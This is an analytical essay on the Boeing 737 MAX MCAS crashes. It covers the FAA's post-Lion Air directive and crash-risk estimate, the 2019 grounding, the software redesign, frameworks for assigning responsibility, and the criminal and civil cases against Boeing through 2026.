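On 6 November, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin to add to the crew manual. It warned that false angle-of-attack data could make the trim system push the nose down repeatedly until pilots used both cutout switches. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, which airlines must obey. It required crews to use the runaway stabilizer procedure if the stabilizer moved on its own and they noticed any of nine signs, such as a stick shaker on one side or an autopilot that would not engage.

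These instructions were useful. The Lion Air captain had trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times, and he would have learned from the bulletin that trimming alone could not end the problem. But neither document mentioned MCAS, so pilots still did not know what the system was or why it moved the stabilizer.

The FAA had named MCAS in a draft of the directive and then deleted the name. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, later wrote to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the name might have confused a crew in an emergency because it appeared nowhere in the pilots' documents. He added that the FAA wanted crews to recognize a runaway stabilizer instead of troubleshooting MCAS. Omitting an unfamiliar name makes sense in a checklist, but pilots read a directive on the ground, where they have time to learn a new name. The name was unfamiliar only because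 the FAA had let Boeing remove it from the manual in 2016.

Mica Endsley, the human factors specialist who testified to Congress, thought the directive "clearly insufficient". Its list of signs was too long and too general to help a crew identify an MCAS failure. The directive also directed crews to a procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which looks different from an MCAS failure, and it required no training.

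Boeing finally named MCAS on 10 November in a message to all its 737 customers, many of whom had asked for more information. The message explained what activated MCAS, how far and how fast it moved the stabilizer, and that it could act repeatedly. Most MAX pilots and airlines learned that the system existed from this message or from the news reports that followed.

On 27 November, Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union in Fort Worth, Texas. One Boeing official rejected the criticism that a single fault could cause MCAS to fail, arguing that "the function and the trained pilot" worked together as one system. A union representative replied that the Lion Air pilots had not known MCAS was on the aircraft. The Boeing officials were already planning to stop MCAS from activating repeatedly, and one expected the software to be ready in about six weeks.

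### How the FAA estimated the risk

On 3 December, FAA staff estimated how many people would die if Boeing never fixed MCAS. In outline, their method combines how often a fault will occur over a fleet's remaining life, how often it will cause a crash, and how many people each crash will kill. They estimated more than 15 fatal crashes, or about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths.

The estimate assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. It also assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly to a false MCAS activation, that each failure would kill everyone on board, and that five people on the ground would die for every 100 in the aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes these inputs but gives no sensor failure rate, which can be roughly calculated from the other figures. If one false activation in 100 causes a crash, the estimated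 15 crashes require about 1,500 false activations. Over 4,800 × 30 = 144,000 aircraft-years, that is about one false activation per 96 aircraft-years.

The FAA's figures showed in December 2018 that MCAS could not stay as it was, because the projected crash rate was far above the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Even if all 4,800 aircraft flew day and night for 30 years, they would log only about 1.26 billion hours, so the projected 15 crashes would be about 12 times the limit. At a more realistic 3,000 hours a year for each aircraft, the rate would be about 35 times the limit.

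### Why the aircraft kept flying

The FAA did not intend to leave it as it was. It had decided by early November that MCAS needed a design change, and it expected Boeing to deliver one by July 2019. The relevant risk was therefore the risk over the next seven months, when the fleet would be much smaller than 4,800 aircraft. With an average of about 400 in service, the FAA's assumptions imply

15 × (400 × 7/12) / 144,000 ≈ 0.02

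crashes before July, or about a 2 percent chance of one. A regulator could reasonably have found that acceptable for a temporary period, although 2 percent is high for a fault it already understood. The prediction of 15 crashes is often cited as proof that the FAA knowingly let a doomed aircraft fly. In Polek (2019), *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, for instance, committee chairman Peter DeFazio calls for an investigation into why the FAA did not ground the MAX after making it. But the prediction covered decades in which nobody fixed MCAS.

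The weakness in the FAA's estimate was its assumption about crews. The following table changes only that assumption.

| Crews that fail to respond properly | Expected crashes by July 2019 | Expected crashes over the fleet's life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, as the FAA assumed | 0.02 | 15 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 150 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.2 | 750 |

The FAA's confidence in crews came partly from the night flight from Denpasar to Jakarta, whose crew had recovered. The FAA concluded from the recorder data that an average airline crew with no prior knowledge of MCAS could identify the problem and handle it using existing procedures. But one recovery was not enough to show what an average crew could do. The next crew to fly the aircraft had failed, and the Denpasar crew had a third pilot in the cockpit, which the FAA may not have known.

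The first crash was also a reason to doubt the estimate. When Lion Air 610 crashed, the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours, or some 170 aircraft-years at 3,000 hours a year. On the FAA's figures, the chance of an MCAS crash by then was under 2 percent. It would have been prudent to ask whether sensors or crews failed more often than the estimate assumed, even though the crash could have been bad luck and the FAA was studying this risk only because it had happened.

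On 17 December, six days after a review board in the FAA's Seattle office had discussed the estimate, Boeing gave the FAA a long presentation on how it had developed and certified MCAS. HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* reports that the presentation described the simulator tests, which had left out a failed sensor and its warnings. The FAA could therefore have seen that Boeing had never tested crews against the failure that had just destroyed an aircraft. It still did not know about the test pilot who had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in 2012.

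It is unclear how far up the FAA the estimate went. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with its details, and the FAA did not answer DeFazio's question about who else had known of it. When Bahrami briefed DeFazio in February 2019, the FAA described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". The agency's Seattle staff had begun their first detailed analysis of MCAS in January and had not finished it when the second aircraft crashed.

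Bahrami defended the decision by saying that the directive was temporary, that work on the software had begun at once, and that airliners depend on their pilots in many other emergencies. Dickson's defense was weaker. He told Congress that the FAA had not really known the root cause of the Lion Air crash, but he later acknowledged in written answers that the agency had known a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down.

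After Lion Air, the FAA was relying on pilots to handle a failure that had killed one of the two crews known to have faced it. Bahrami was right that aircraft depend on pilots, and grounding an airliner is a drastic step, but the FAA could have reduced the risk without grounding the fleet, for example by requiring simulator practice or stopping new deliveries. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

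### Training for the revised software

On 13 December 2018, the FAA asked Boeing to propose pilot training for the new version of MCAS. Boeing replied on 30 January that pilots moving from the 737 NG needed only Level A training, which consists of reading printed material. It argued that the differences MCAS made between the two aircraft did not affect pilots' knowledge, skills or abilities, or the safety of flight. It also stood by its original reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual.

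This training was for a corrected MCAS that would be less likely to act on false data, which partly excuses Boeing. But pilots were still flying with the old version, and three months earlier one crew had lost control of an aircraft because of it.

The FAA official responsible for MAX training replied on 1 March. He agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned Boeing that it was proceeding "at risk", meaning that the FAA might reject it. Level A training is suitable only if pilots can fly safely even when they haven't read the material or have forgotten it, and he doubted that the new software met that condition. He also reminded Boeing that it had originally presented MCAS as operating far outside normal flight. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, the day for which the two sides had scheduled simulator tests in Miami.

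### Three days in March

Ethiopian 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. The next day the FAA told other regulators that it had no data on which to base conclusions or action. By 12 March, authorities in China, Australia, Singapore, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. Airlines elsewhere, including some in Brazil, India and South Korea, had also stopped flying it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Preliminary Investigative Findings Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) lists Canada and the European Union among those that acted before the United States. On the evening of 12 March, Dan Elwell, the FAA's acting head, still said that its review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for a grounding.

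Two pieces of evidence led the FAA to change its decision and ground the fleet. The first was satellite tracking data, which the FAA received on 11 March and analysed into the early hours of 13 March. The second was a flap actuator, part of the mechanism that moves the flaps, which investigators found at the crash site in the retracted position. MCAS could act only with the flaps up. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed Bahrami the overlaid flight paths of the two accident aircraft and told him about the actuator. He went to Elwell's office and said the FAA had to ground the fleet, which it did at three that afternoon.

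The FAA waited for evidence that the crashes had a common cause, while other regulators acted because they could not rule one out. The FAA's approach protects airlines from having aircraft grounded over a coincidence, and no one died because of the delay. But the approach was hard to defend after the December estimate, which implied only about a 1 percent chance of a second MCAS crash between late October and 10 March. When another new MAX crashed minutes after take-off, either the cause was unrelated or the estimate that had justified further flights was badly wrong. A cautious regulator would have grounded the aircraft while it found out which was true.

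### What the redesign changed

Boeing had expected to finish the software in about six weeks, but it took two years. At first, Boeing's engineers concentrated on what activated MCAS and what reset it. The FAA then widened the review to the whole Speed Trim System, and further problems appeared. In January 2020, new monitoring software prevented both flight control computers on a test aircraft from starting properly, and in April Boeing announced two more software problems. The FAA put more than 40 people on the review full time and made all the compliance findings on the new MCAS without delegating any to Boeing's employees.

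The FAA matched each required correction to one of seven safety issues.

| What had gone wrong | What changed |
|---|---|
| One false sensor reading could activate MCAS | MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Releasing the trim switch allowed another command | MCAS acts once each time the angle of attack rises above its threshold, and the trim switch no longer resets it |
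| Repeated commands could overpower the elevator | MCAS stops while pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the nose |
| Crews could not manage the stabilizer and the other effects of a failed sensor | Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures, and pilots needed new training |
| The AOA Disagree alert did not work on most aircraft | The alert works on every MAX |
| A repair shop sent out a miscalibrated sensor | The repair manual requires a final independent check, and airlines had to test both sensors before returning an aircraft to service |
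| A rare computer fault, found during the review, could move the stabilizer | Two flight control computers check each other's commands |

The sensor comparison would have prevented MCAS from acting on either accident flight. The two readings differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and by as much as 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one. The comparison has to allow for small differences, which are normal because the sensors sit on opposite sides of the nose. If the readings differ too much, MCAS stays off and a "Speed Trim Fail" message appears, which requires no action from the crew. The aircraft then lacks the extra column resistance that MCAS provides, but pilots need that only in rare manoeuvres.

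Another change would probably have been enough on its own, even without the second sensor. MCAS now acts only if the reading rises from below the threshold to above it after the flaps are up and the pilot is flying by hand. On both accident flights, the false reading was already high when the crew raised the flaps, so the new software would not have registered a rise. Boeing could have made this change at any time after 2016 without adding equipment, including in the months after the Lion Air accident if its engineers had treated it as urgent.

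MCAS can still move the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees in the nose-down direction, the limit from the 2016 redesign. But that is now the most it can move it in one event, even if the pilot trims during the event. A separate limit depends on the stabilizer's existing position, which the original version did not take into account.

According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the new software also uses both flight control computers at the same time, so each can detect a false trim command from the other and shut it down. This protects against a fault that was unrelated to angle of attack and played no part in either crash. The review also found that some wiring for the trim motor did not meet the separation rules, so Boeing had to change it. The FAA had certified the original design, which is a reason not to treat its finding of compliance as proof that an aircraft meets every rule.

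The AOA Disagree alert now stays on after landing so that mechanics can see it. That would have helped in Jakarta, where the mechanics had only the captain's incomplete log entry. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), written by experts who took no part in the original certification, records that Boeing also added the alert to the signs that a crew's airspeed readings may be unreliable, which connects a sensor fault to a procedure pilots can use.

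The most visible change was in training. Pilots had to complete a simulator session before they flew the MAX again, a requirement Boeing had spent years trying to avoid. Boeing and the FAA also tested the new procedures and alerts with crews from airlines that operated the MAX, chosen to represent a range of experience. The original hazard tests had relied on Boeing's own pilots.

The FAA's requirements became stricter while it was reviewing the design. Its preliminary summary of August 2020 required that safe flight not depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable stabilizer failure, but listed this only under the rare computer fault. For the problems that the accident crews had faced, it required that pilots have the means to recognize and respond to unwanted stabilizer movement. The final version, published on 18 November 2020, the day the FAA lifted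 the grounding order, applied the stricter requirement to those problems too. Safety could no longer depend on pilots acting within seconds, as it had in Boeing's original safety analysis.

### What remained in dispute

The redesign stopped a failed sensor from moving the stabilizer, but the failure can still set off a false stick shaker and make the two pilots' displays disagree about speed and altitude. The 737 MAX lacks the central alerting system that Boeing's more modern airliners have, which sorts warnings by urgency and helps pilots decide what to deal with first. The FAA evaluated the MAX's alerts together with the new procedures and training, and found that they met the rules.

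Critics could reply that the FAA had also approved the original alerts. But retrofitting a central system would be expensive and would make the MAX less like the older 737s that many of its pilots also fly. The redesign strengthens the FAA's position by making the consequences of a slow response much less severe, though confusion close to the ground is still dangerous.

Regulators also disagreed over whether two angle-of-attack sensors are enough. Two sensors can reveal that one is wrong but not which one, whereas with a third, the system can reject the reading that disagrees with the other two. This matters little for MCAS, which can stay off when the sensors disagree, but more for the stick shaker and the airspeed displays, which pilots need throughout a flight. The third source can be another vane on the nose or a software estimate of the angle based on other measurements.

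When the European Union's regulator, EASA, cleared the MAX to fly again in January 2021, it accepted two angle-of-attack sensors for the time being. Boeing agreed to make the aircraft more resistant to sensor failures and to study whether to modernize the alerts. In December 2020, the US Congress had passed a law requiring a modern alerting system on airliners certified more than two years later. The MAX 7 and MAX 10, two versions still awaiting approval, missed that deadline, and Congress exempted them in December 2022. In exchange, it required an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker. Airlines must fit both to their existing MAX aircraft within three years after the FAA certifies the MAX 10.

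There was less progress on how manufacturers should predict pilots' responses. In May 2023 the manufacturers' association GAMA (2023) published a review of the recommendations that followed the crashes. Its working group was still making proposals on assumptions about crews, pilot response times and how to choose representative pilots for tests. The FAA had removed the MAX's dependence on a quick pilot response to a stabilizer failure, but manufacturers still had to estimate how pilots would react for other systems and other aircraft.

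## Who held control and who was held responsible

Boeing and the FAA repaired MCAS without having to determine who had controlled it while it was dangerous. That depends on what each party knew about the software and whether that party had the means, time and reason to change or stop it. The table lists Boeing and the FAA twice because the result for each differs before and after November 2018, when both learned from the Lion Air flight recorder what a false sensor reading could do.

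| Party | What it knew about MCAS | What it could change | Time and reason to act | In control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, March 2016 to October 2018 | One sensor could activate it repeatedly, and a slow pilot could lose the aircraft | The software, the manual and the proposed training | More than two years, but its engineers expected crews to cope | Yes, as a company |
| Boeing, November 2018 to March 2019 | The failure had probably caused a crash | The same, and it could stop deliveries | Four months, after 189 deaths | Yes |
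| Boeing's suppliers | Little beyond their own components | Those components, within Boeing's requirements | Time, but no evident reason | No |
| FAA, until October 2018 | Mostly the earlier, weaker version | Its approval, the training and what it delegated | Years, but Boeing's documents raised little concern | No |
| FAA, November 2018 to March 2019 | The failure, and its own estimate of future crashes | Whether the fleet flew | Four months and a strong reason | Yes |
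| Authorized representatives | Some knew about the single sensor or the slow pilot | They could withhold a finding or alert the FAA | Years, but Boeing employed them | In part |
| Foreign regulators | What Boeing and the FAA passed on | Whether the aircraft flew in their countries | Little reason before the first crash, more after it | In part, after the first crash |
| Airlines | Almost nothing before the first crash, an outline afterwards | Crew training, and whether to fly the aircraft | The same | In part, after the first crash |
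| Repair shops and mechanics | Nothing | The sensor, but not MCAS | Time, but no sign that the replacement was faulty | No |
| Pilots | Nothing at Lion Air, a notice at Ethiopian | Trim, flaps and the cutout switches | Every reason, but only minutes | In part |

Before the first crash, Boeing's own files contained a reason to protect MCAS against a false sensor reading. The people at the June 2016 review meeting saw no such reason, which leaves the verdict on Boeing for that period open to challenge. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found a November 2012 email in which an engineer compared two test pilots. The one in the simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond, while the other, helped by good teamwork, had reacted in about four. The engineer asked whether pilots trained on the system would react quickly enough to justify a hazardous rating, or whether Boeing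 should "step up to catastrophic" because some would not.

A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor, because the FAA does not accept a design in which one component's failure can cause a catastrophe. The engineer was willing to consider the lower rating only for pilots who knew about the system, but Boeing later removed mention of it from their manual.

At least four authorized representatives, who acted on the FAA's behalf, prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of the documents that recorded the slow pilot's result. They had this finding for years, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA.

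The FAA was also partly responsible. JATR's reviewers, whom the committee quotes, could find no studies to support the figure the FAA's guidance gave manufacturers for how quickly pilots recognize and respond to a failure, and the agency could not show where the figure came from. In May 2019 Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told Congress that MCAS seemed to him to be safety-critical. That label would have brought closer scrutiny if the FAA had applied it during certification.

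### The engineer who approved the redesign

The tracing condition requires that somebody understood both MCAS and their own accountability for it. The obvious candidate is Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, who told the committee's staff in 2020 that he had been responsible for the aircraft's requirements, design, testing and certification. When he approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a pilot's slow response in the simulator had led to a catastrophic result. He learned of the simulator result only while preparing for the interview, and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program, had not known of it either.

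Part of the explanation is how Boeing organized its engineers. They reported to the heads of their own specialties, such as structures or propulsion, not directly to Teal. He liked to say that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". This arrangement gives engineers some protection from a program manager trying to meet a schedule. But it also allowed specialists to raise a concern about MCAS, settle it among themselves and never take it to the person who had approved the change.

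Teal approved a fourfold increase in how far an automatic function could move the stabilizer. The three facts he lacked all bore directly on what would happen if that function acted when it should not. A chief engineer cannot know every detail of an airliner and has to trust other people's work, but Teal could have asked about the effects of such a failure without any special knowledge of MCAS.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording allows a more generous verdict, because they also accept a person who is only in a position to understand the system. Teal was certainly in that position. But if that is enough, Boeing met the tracing condition, and meeting it did nothing to prevent the crashes. The condition is more useful if it requires the person to understand the system when approving it, and on that reading Teal did not meet it.

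Teal may not have fully accepted accountability for what the aircraft does. When the committee's staff asked whether following Boeing's process had made the MAX safe, he answered that the aircraft "has been determined as safe" because Boeing had defined, delivered and certified it. That is accountability for completing a process, which is easier to accept. Boeing had rewarded him on similar grounds, giving him restricted shares after the MAX's first flight in January 2016 for his leadership and for helping to keep the program on schedule.

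Of the people the committee describes, the engineer who asked about the single sensor in December 2015 comes closest to meeting the condition. The engineer understood the weakness and, as an authorized representative, had a formal duty to the FAA. But the engineer had no power over the program and apparently did not pursue the concern after colleagues played it down.

### Three readings of the evidence

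It is largely right to say that control was so divided that no individual had enough of it. A counterexample would be a person who knew how MCAS could fail, had the authority to change it and decided not to. The published record of the years before Lion Air 610 contains no such person.

The distributed-control reading fails for organizations, because in 2016 Boeing owned the software and its employees collectively had all the relevant knowledge. It also explains the second crash poorly, because by then both Boeing and the FAA knew the essential facts, and each could have stopped the aircraft from flying.

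A better reading is that Boeing, as an organization, had the knowledge and the means to prevent the failure and did not use them. This reading would be weaker if the warnings stand out only in hindsight. The committee collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and the engineers on any new airliner presumably ask thousands of questions about failures that never happen. If the records on the MAX's other systems contained just as many dismissed concerns, the June 2016 emails would look like ordinary engineering discussion. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

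The objection is stronger against the emails than against the slow pilot's result, which Boeing kept in successive versions of one document for three years. This reading would also be weaker if a safer design had been impractical, but Boeing had already built one for the tanker. It would be weaker, too, if the FAA had known everything Boeing knew and approved the design anyway. But the FAA did not know about the slow pilot, and the officials who decided on the training did not know about the redesign.

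It is not obvious that an organization knows something if its employees each know only part of it and none has put the parts together. This does not seem to be much of an excuse for Boeing, because Boeing decided who reported to whom and what a manager had to see before approving a change. It was therefore responsible for whether anyone could put the parts together.

The remaining possibility is that the crews kept enough control to save their aircraft. The crew from Denpasar did so, and the NTSB believes that the Ethiopian crew could have. Evidence against this would be a finding that the aircraft were beyond saving before any crew could reasonably have identified the problem. So would a simulator study in which a large number of unwarned airline crews faced the original failure, with all its alarms, and many lost control. Neither result is available, so recovery cannot be ruled out.

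The NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights responded differently from one another, and that none of them, including the crew that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. So although the safe landing shows that recovery was possible, it is poor evidence that the safety analysis was sound. The crews had some control over the system for a few minutes, but they had to identify it before they could stop it.

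Responsibility for the Lion Air crash therefore rests mainly with Boeing, though several others could have prevented it. The FAA bears much more responsibility for the Ethiopian crash than for the Lion Air crash. Mistakes by both crews do not change this, because Boeing had designed an aircraft that required crews to make almost no mistakes.

### Leveson, many hands and the moral crumple zone

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Her theory suits the MCAS accidents, in which no part of the software broke. Lawmakers set limits for regulators, regulators for manufacturers, managers for engineers, and operators for the machine itself. People at each level need information from below to know whether those limits are holding, and they act on a mental model of whatever they control.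 Accidents happen when a necessary limit is missing or unenforced, or when someone's model no longer matches reality.

Leveson's approach fits the MCAS accidents closely. FAA officials thought MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees, Boeing's engineers assumed pilots would trim promptly, and the Lion Air pilots did not know about MCAS. Each group could act sensibly on what it believed and still contribute to a crash. The approach also explains why searching for a broken component is unhelpful here, since MCAS responded to a false sensor reading as its designers had specified.

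Leveson's hierarchy fits the MAX badly in one respect. The FAA was formally above Boeing but depended on it for information, and many of the people checking compliance for the FAA were Boeing employees. Extra lines on the diagram could represent this, but they would make it less accurate to describe one level as supervising another. Leveson also cares more about preventing accidents than about assigning blame. Her model shows where control was missing, but not who should be held responsible for that.

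That second question is the problem of many hands, a phrase the political theorist Dennis Thompson popularized in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued that individuals remain responsible for what they personally contributed, and he rejected the habit of blaming either whoever is at the top or the institution as a whole.

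The June 2016 review is a good example of the problem of many hands. One person asked a question, another gave a reassuring answer, and those at a meeting agreed that no redesign was needed. Each contribution was small and could be defended. But the phrase "many hands" can overstate how many people were involved. The committee names the two managers who approved the redesign and the pilot who asked to remove MCAS from the manual, and it had the emails of the engineers who discussed the sensor. The number of people involved was less of a difficulty for Boeing than its failure to require any of them to bring the facts together.

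In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examines people who are blamed too easily. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators misread the situation and shut off the pumps that could have cooled the core, which made the accident much worse. But their control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also put off dealing with filters that kept causing trouble. Within two weeks, a newspaper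 headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. Even the presidential commission that criticized the plant's management wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if not for human failures.

The MAX accidents closely resemble this case. Operators made real mistakes with misleading instruments, in a situation that designers had not prepared them for. In November 2018, Boeing argued that MCAS and the trained pilot formed one system. That argument also put the pilot in the crumple zone, because it made him the part that had failed.

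However, the idea doesn't explain well where the blame ended up. Criticism of the pilots continued, but most official investigators put the design first among the causes, and Boeing eventually accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in court. The blame probably shifted because there was a second crash within five months of the first. After Lion Air alone, people could still treat the accident as a problem of one airline's maintenance and one crew.

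Elish's idea may fit Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot, better than it fits the crews. He did not design MCAS and may not have known it had been redesigned when he asked the FAA to remove it from the manual. Yet he was the only person US prosecutors put on trial. It doesn't fit him perfectly, because he himself tried to talk airlines out of simulator training, and he had far more freedom than an operator in a failing control room.

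### How investigators divided responsibility

KNKT listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. Five concern the aircraft's development:

- Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, which followed industry guidance but proved wrong
- an incomplete review of the alarms and other effects that would accompany the failure
- MCAS's reliance on one sensor
- the lack of guidance about MCAS in manuals and training
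- the AOA Disagree alert that did not work

The other factors are the repair shop's miscalibration of the sensor, the doubtful test after its installation, the previous crew's incomplete log entry, and the accident crew's difficulty in managing the emergency. KNKT noted that instructors had already seen similar weaknesses in the two pilots during training.

The Lion Air accident report lists the contributing factors roughly in the order of events, not by importance. This suits a body that does not assign blame, but it puts a missing log entry beside a decision that affected every MAX in the world. The Ethiopian aircraft had no miscalibrated replacement sensor, no doubtful installation test and no incomplete log entry from a flight the night before. Both crashes involved the flawed assumptions, the single sensor, the missing alert and a crew struggling with several alarms. Two accidents are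 too few to prove that the design mattered most, but they show that a MAX could crash this way without the mistakes made in Florida, Denpasar and Jakarta.

The House committee was much more willing to assign blame. Its staff described the crashes as the "horrific culmination" of faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness among Boeing's managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA, which they thought had come to serve the company it regulated. Democratic staff wrote the report, so its tone should be treated with some caution, though its main findings rest on Boeing's own documents. A more important limitation is that the committee was unable to interview Forkner and several former senior FAA officials, so it never heard from some of the people on either side of the decision to take MCAS out of the manual.

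### Boeing's criminal case

In January 2021, US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The charge concerned incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS that Boeing employees gave the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which led the group to approve Level B training. It did not cover the reliance on one sensor, the hazard rating, or the lack of software changes after Lion Air 610.

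Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years while Boeing improved its anti-fraud compliance program. AVweb's *Boeing Agrees to Pay $2.5 Billion In DOJ Settlement* lists $1.77 billion for airlines whose aircraft were grounded, $500 million for victims' families, and a government fine of $243.6 million, about a tenth of the total. According to PubKGroup, the Justice Department did not require an independent monitor because it attributed the misconduct to particular individuals and did not consider it widespread.

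In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted Forkner of four counts of wire fraud. His lawyers had argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign. Prosecutors had failed to prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but the verdict did not establish that the FAA had received accurate information. The acquittal still makes the 2021 settlement look odd, since the Justice Department had excused Boeing from a monitor partly because it blamed individuals.

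In January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term was due to end, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight. In May the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to put an adequate compliance program in place. Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July (JURIST, *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case*, 2024). Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because of how diversity policy would affect the choice of a monitor. Fortune (2025) reports that some families had hoped the rejection would lead to a public trial and harsher penalties, but the delay helped Boeing. Prosecutors in the new Trump administration dropped the demand for a guilty plea.

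U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) sets out the terms that replaced it.

| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea, which the judge rejected | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | None if Boeing complied | Yes | None if Boeing complies |
| Fine | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
| New money for families | $500 million | For the judge to decide | $444.5 million |
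| Required spending on compliance and safety | No fixed sum | At least $455 million | At least $455 million |
| Outside supervision | None | An independent monitor | A compliance consultant |

Boeing may choose its own consultant (Fortune, 2025). The two fines add up to the legal maximum, so the plea would have cost Boeing no more in fines than the agreement did. Boeing avoided the conviction and the monitor, but it formally admitted that its employees' conduct was a crime, and it may not contradict that admission in public.

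O'Connor reluctantly dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He had earlier written that Boeing's offence might be considered "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history" (quoted in Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). He agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", FlightGlobal reports, but said he had no authority to block it merely because he disagreed with the government about the public interest.

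Prosecutors defended the agreement partly on the grounds that a jury might acquit Boeing. That concern was reasonable after Forkner's acquittal, but it was less persuasive because Boeing had already admitted the facts in 2021 and offered to plead guilty in 2024. The families were divided. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash victims to reopen criminal case* (2026) quotes Boeing's lawyer as saying that more than 60 families supported the deal and dozens more did not oppose it.

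The families who opposed it appealed and lost on 31 March 2026. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, complains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the appeals court called their challenge to the 2021 agreement premature in 2023, then treated it as too late in 2026. The sequence is as he describes it. In 2022 O'Connor had found that prosecutors broke the law by not consulting the families about the 2021 agreement. In 2026 the appeals court considered the point moot because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that the court refused a rehearing in May 2026 and that its ruling took effect in June. Prosecutors could in principle charge Boeing again if it breaks the 2025 agreement, which runs for at least two years unless prosecutors end it early.

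O'Connor had also ruled in 2022 that the crime directly harmed the passengers. Cassell argues that honest disclosure would have led to pilot training that prevented both crashes. This is plausible if the training had included a simulator session that rehearsed the failure, but less convincing if it had consisted only of written material, because Ethiopian Airlines had sent its pilots a notice about MCAS before flight 302.

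### Regulators and juries

Regulators' penalties did little to settle the questions of responsibility that the criminal case left open. In September 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and Dennis Muilenburg, its former chief executive, paid $1 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had misled investors after the crashes about the MAX's safety. Neither admitted or denied the findings. In September 2025 the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine for later violations, including interference with the independence of safety officials. The authorized representatives who had the slow pilot's result, and apparently did not tell the FAA, were also Boeing employees, although the fine does not concern MCAS.

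Xtra Aerospace, the smallest company involved, received the harshest regulatory sanction. It had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor and lost its repair certificate, while Boeing kept its authority to make compliance findings for the FAA. One practical reason is that the FAA does not have the staff to replace Boeing's representatives. As a result, the company with the most control over MCAS was also the hardest to remove from the system.

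Civil courts went further in holding Boeing responsible. The company admitted in open court that it was 100 percent responsible for the Ethiopian crash, according to *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash feels vindicated* (Finn, 2026). It has settled nearly all the families' claims, and juries have heard only a few.

| Verdict | Victim | Award |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Shikha Garg, a UN environmental worker | More than $28 million |
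| May 2026 | Samya Stumo, who worked for a global health charity | $49.5 million |
| August 2026 | Mick Ryan, a UN engineer | $29 million |

These sums are large compared with the two funds that Boeing set up under its agreements with prosecutors. AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* puts their total at $944.5 million, or about $2.7 million for each of the 346 people who died. Families could claim from the funds and sue as well.

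An admission of liability spares a family from proving that the aircraft was defective. It also removes much of the need for engineers and executives to explain their decisions to a jury, because the remaining question is how much the company should pay. Fortune (2026) reports that Stumo's family announced a lawsuit in 2019 against the FAA, Boeing, Ethiopian Airlines and Rosemount Aerospace, which made the sensors. The family also sought punitive damages from Boeing's executives and suppliers. Those claims did not reach the jury, and Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million to family of 737 MAX crash victim* (2026) reports that the family plans to pursue them on appeal.

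Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case* reports that an appeals court reversed a decision allowing investors to sue Boeing as a group for allegedly concealing the MAX's safety problems.

### A responsibility gap or a failure to enforce it?

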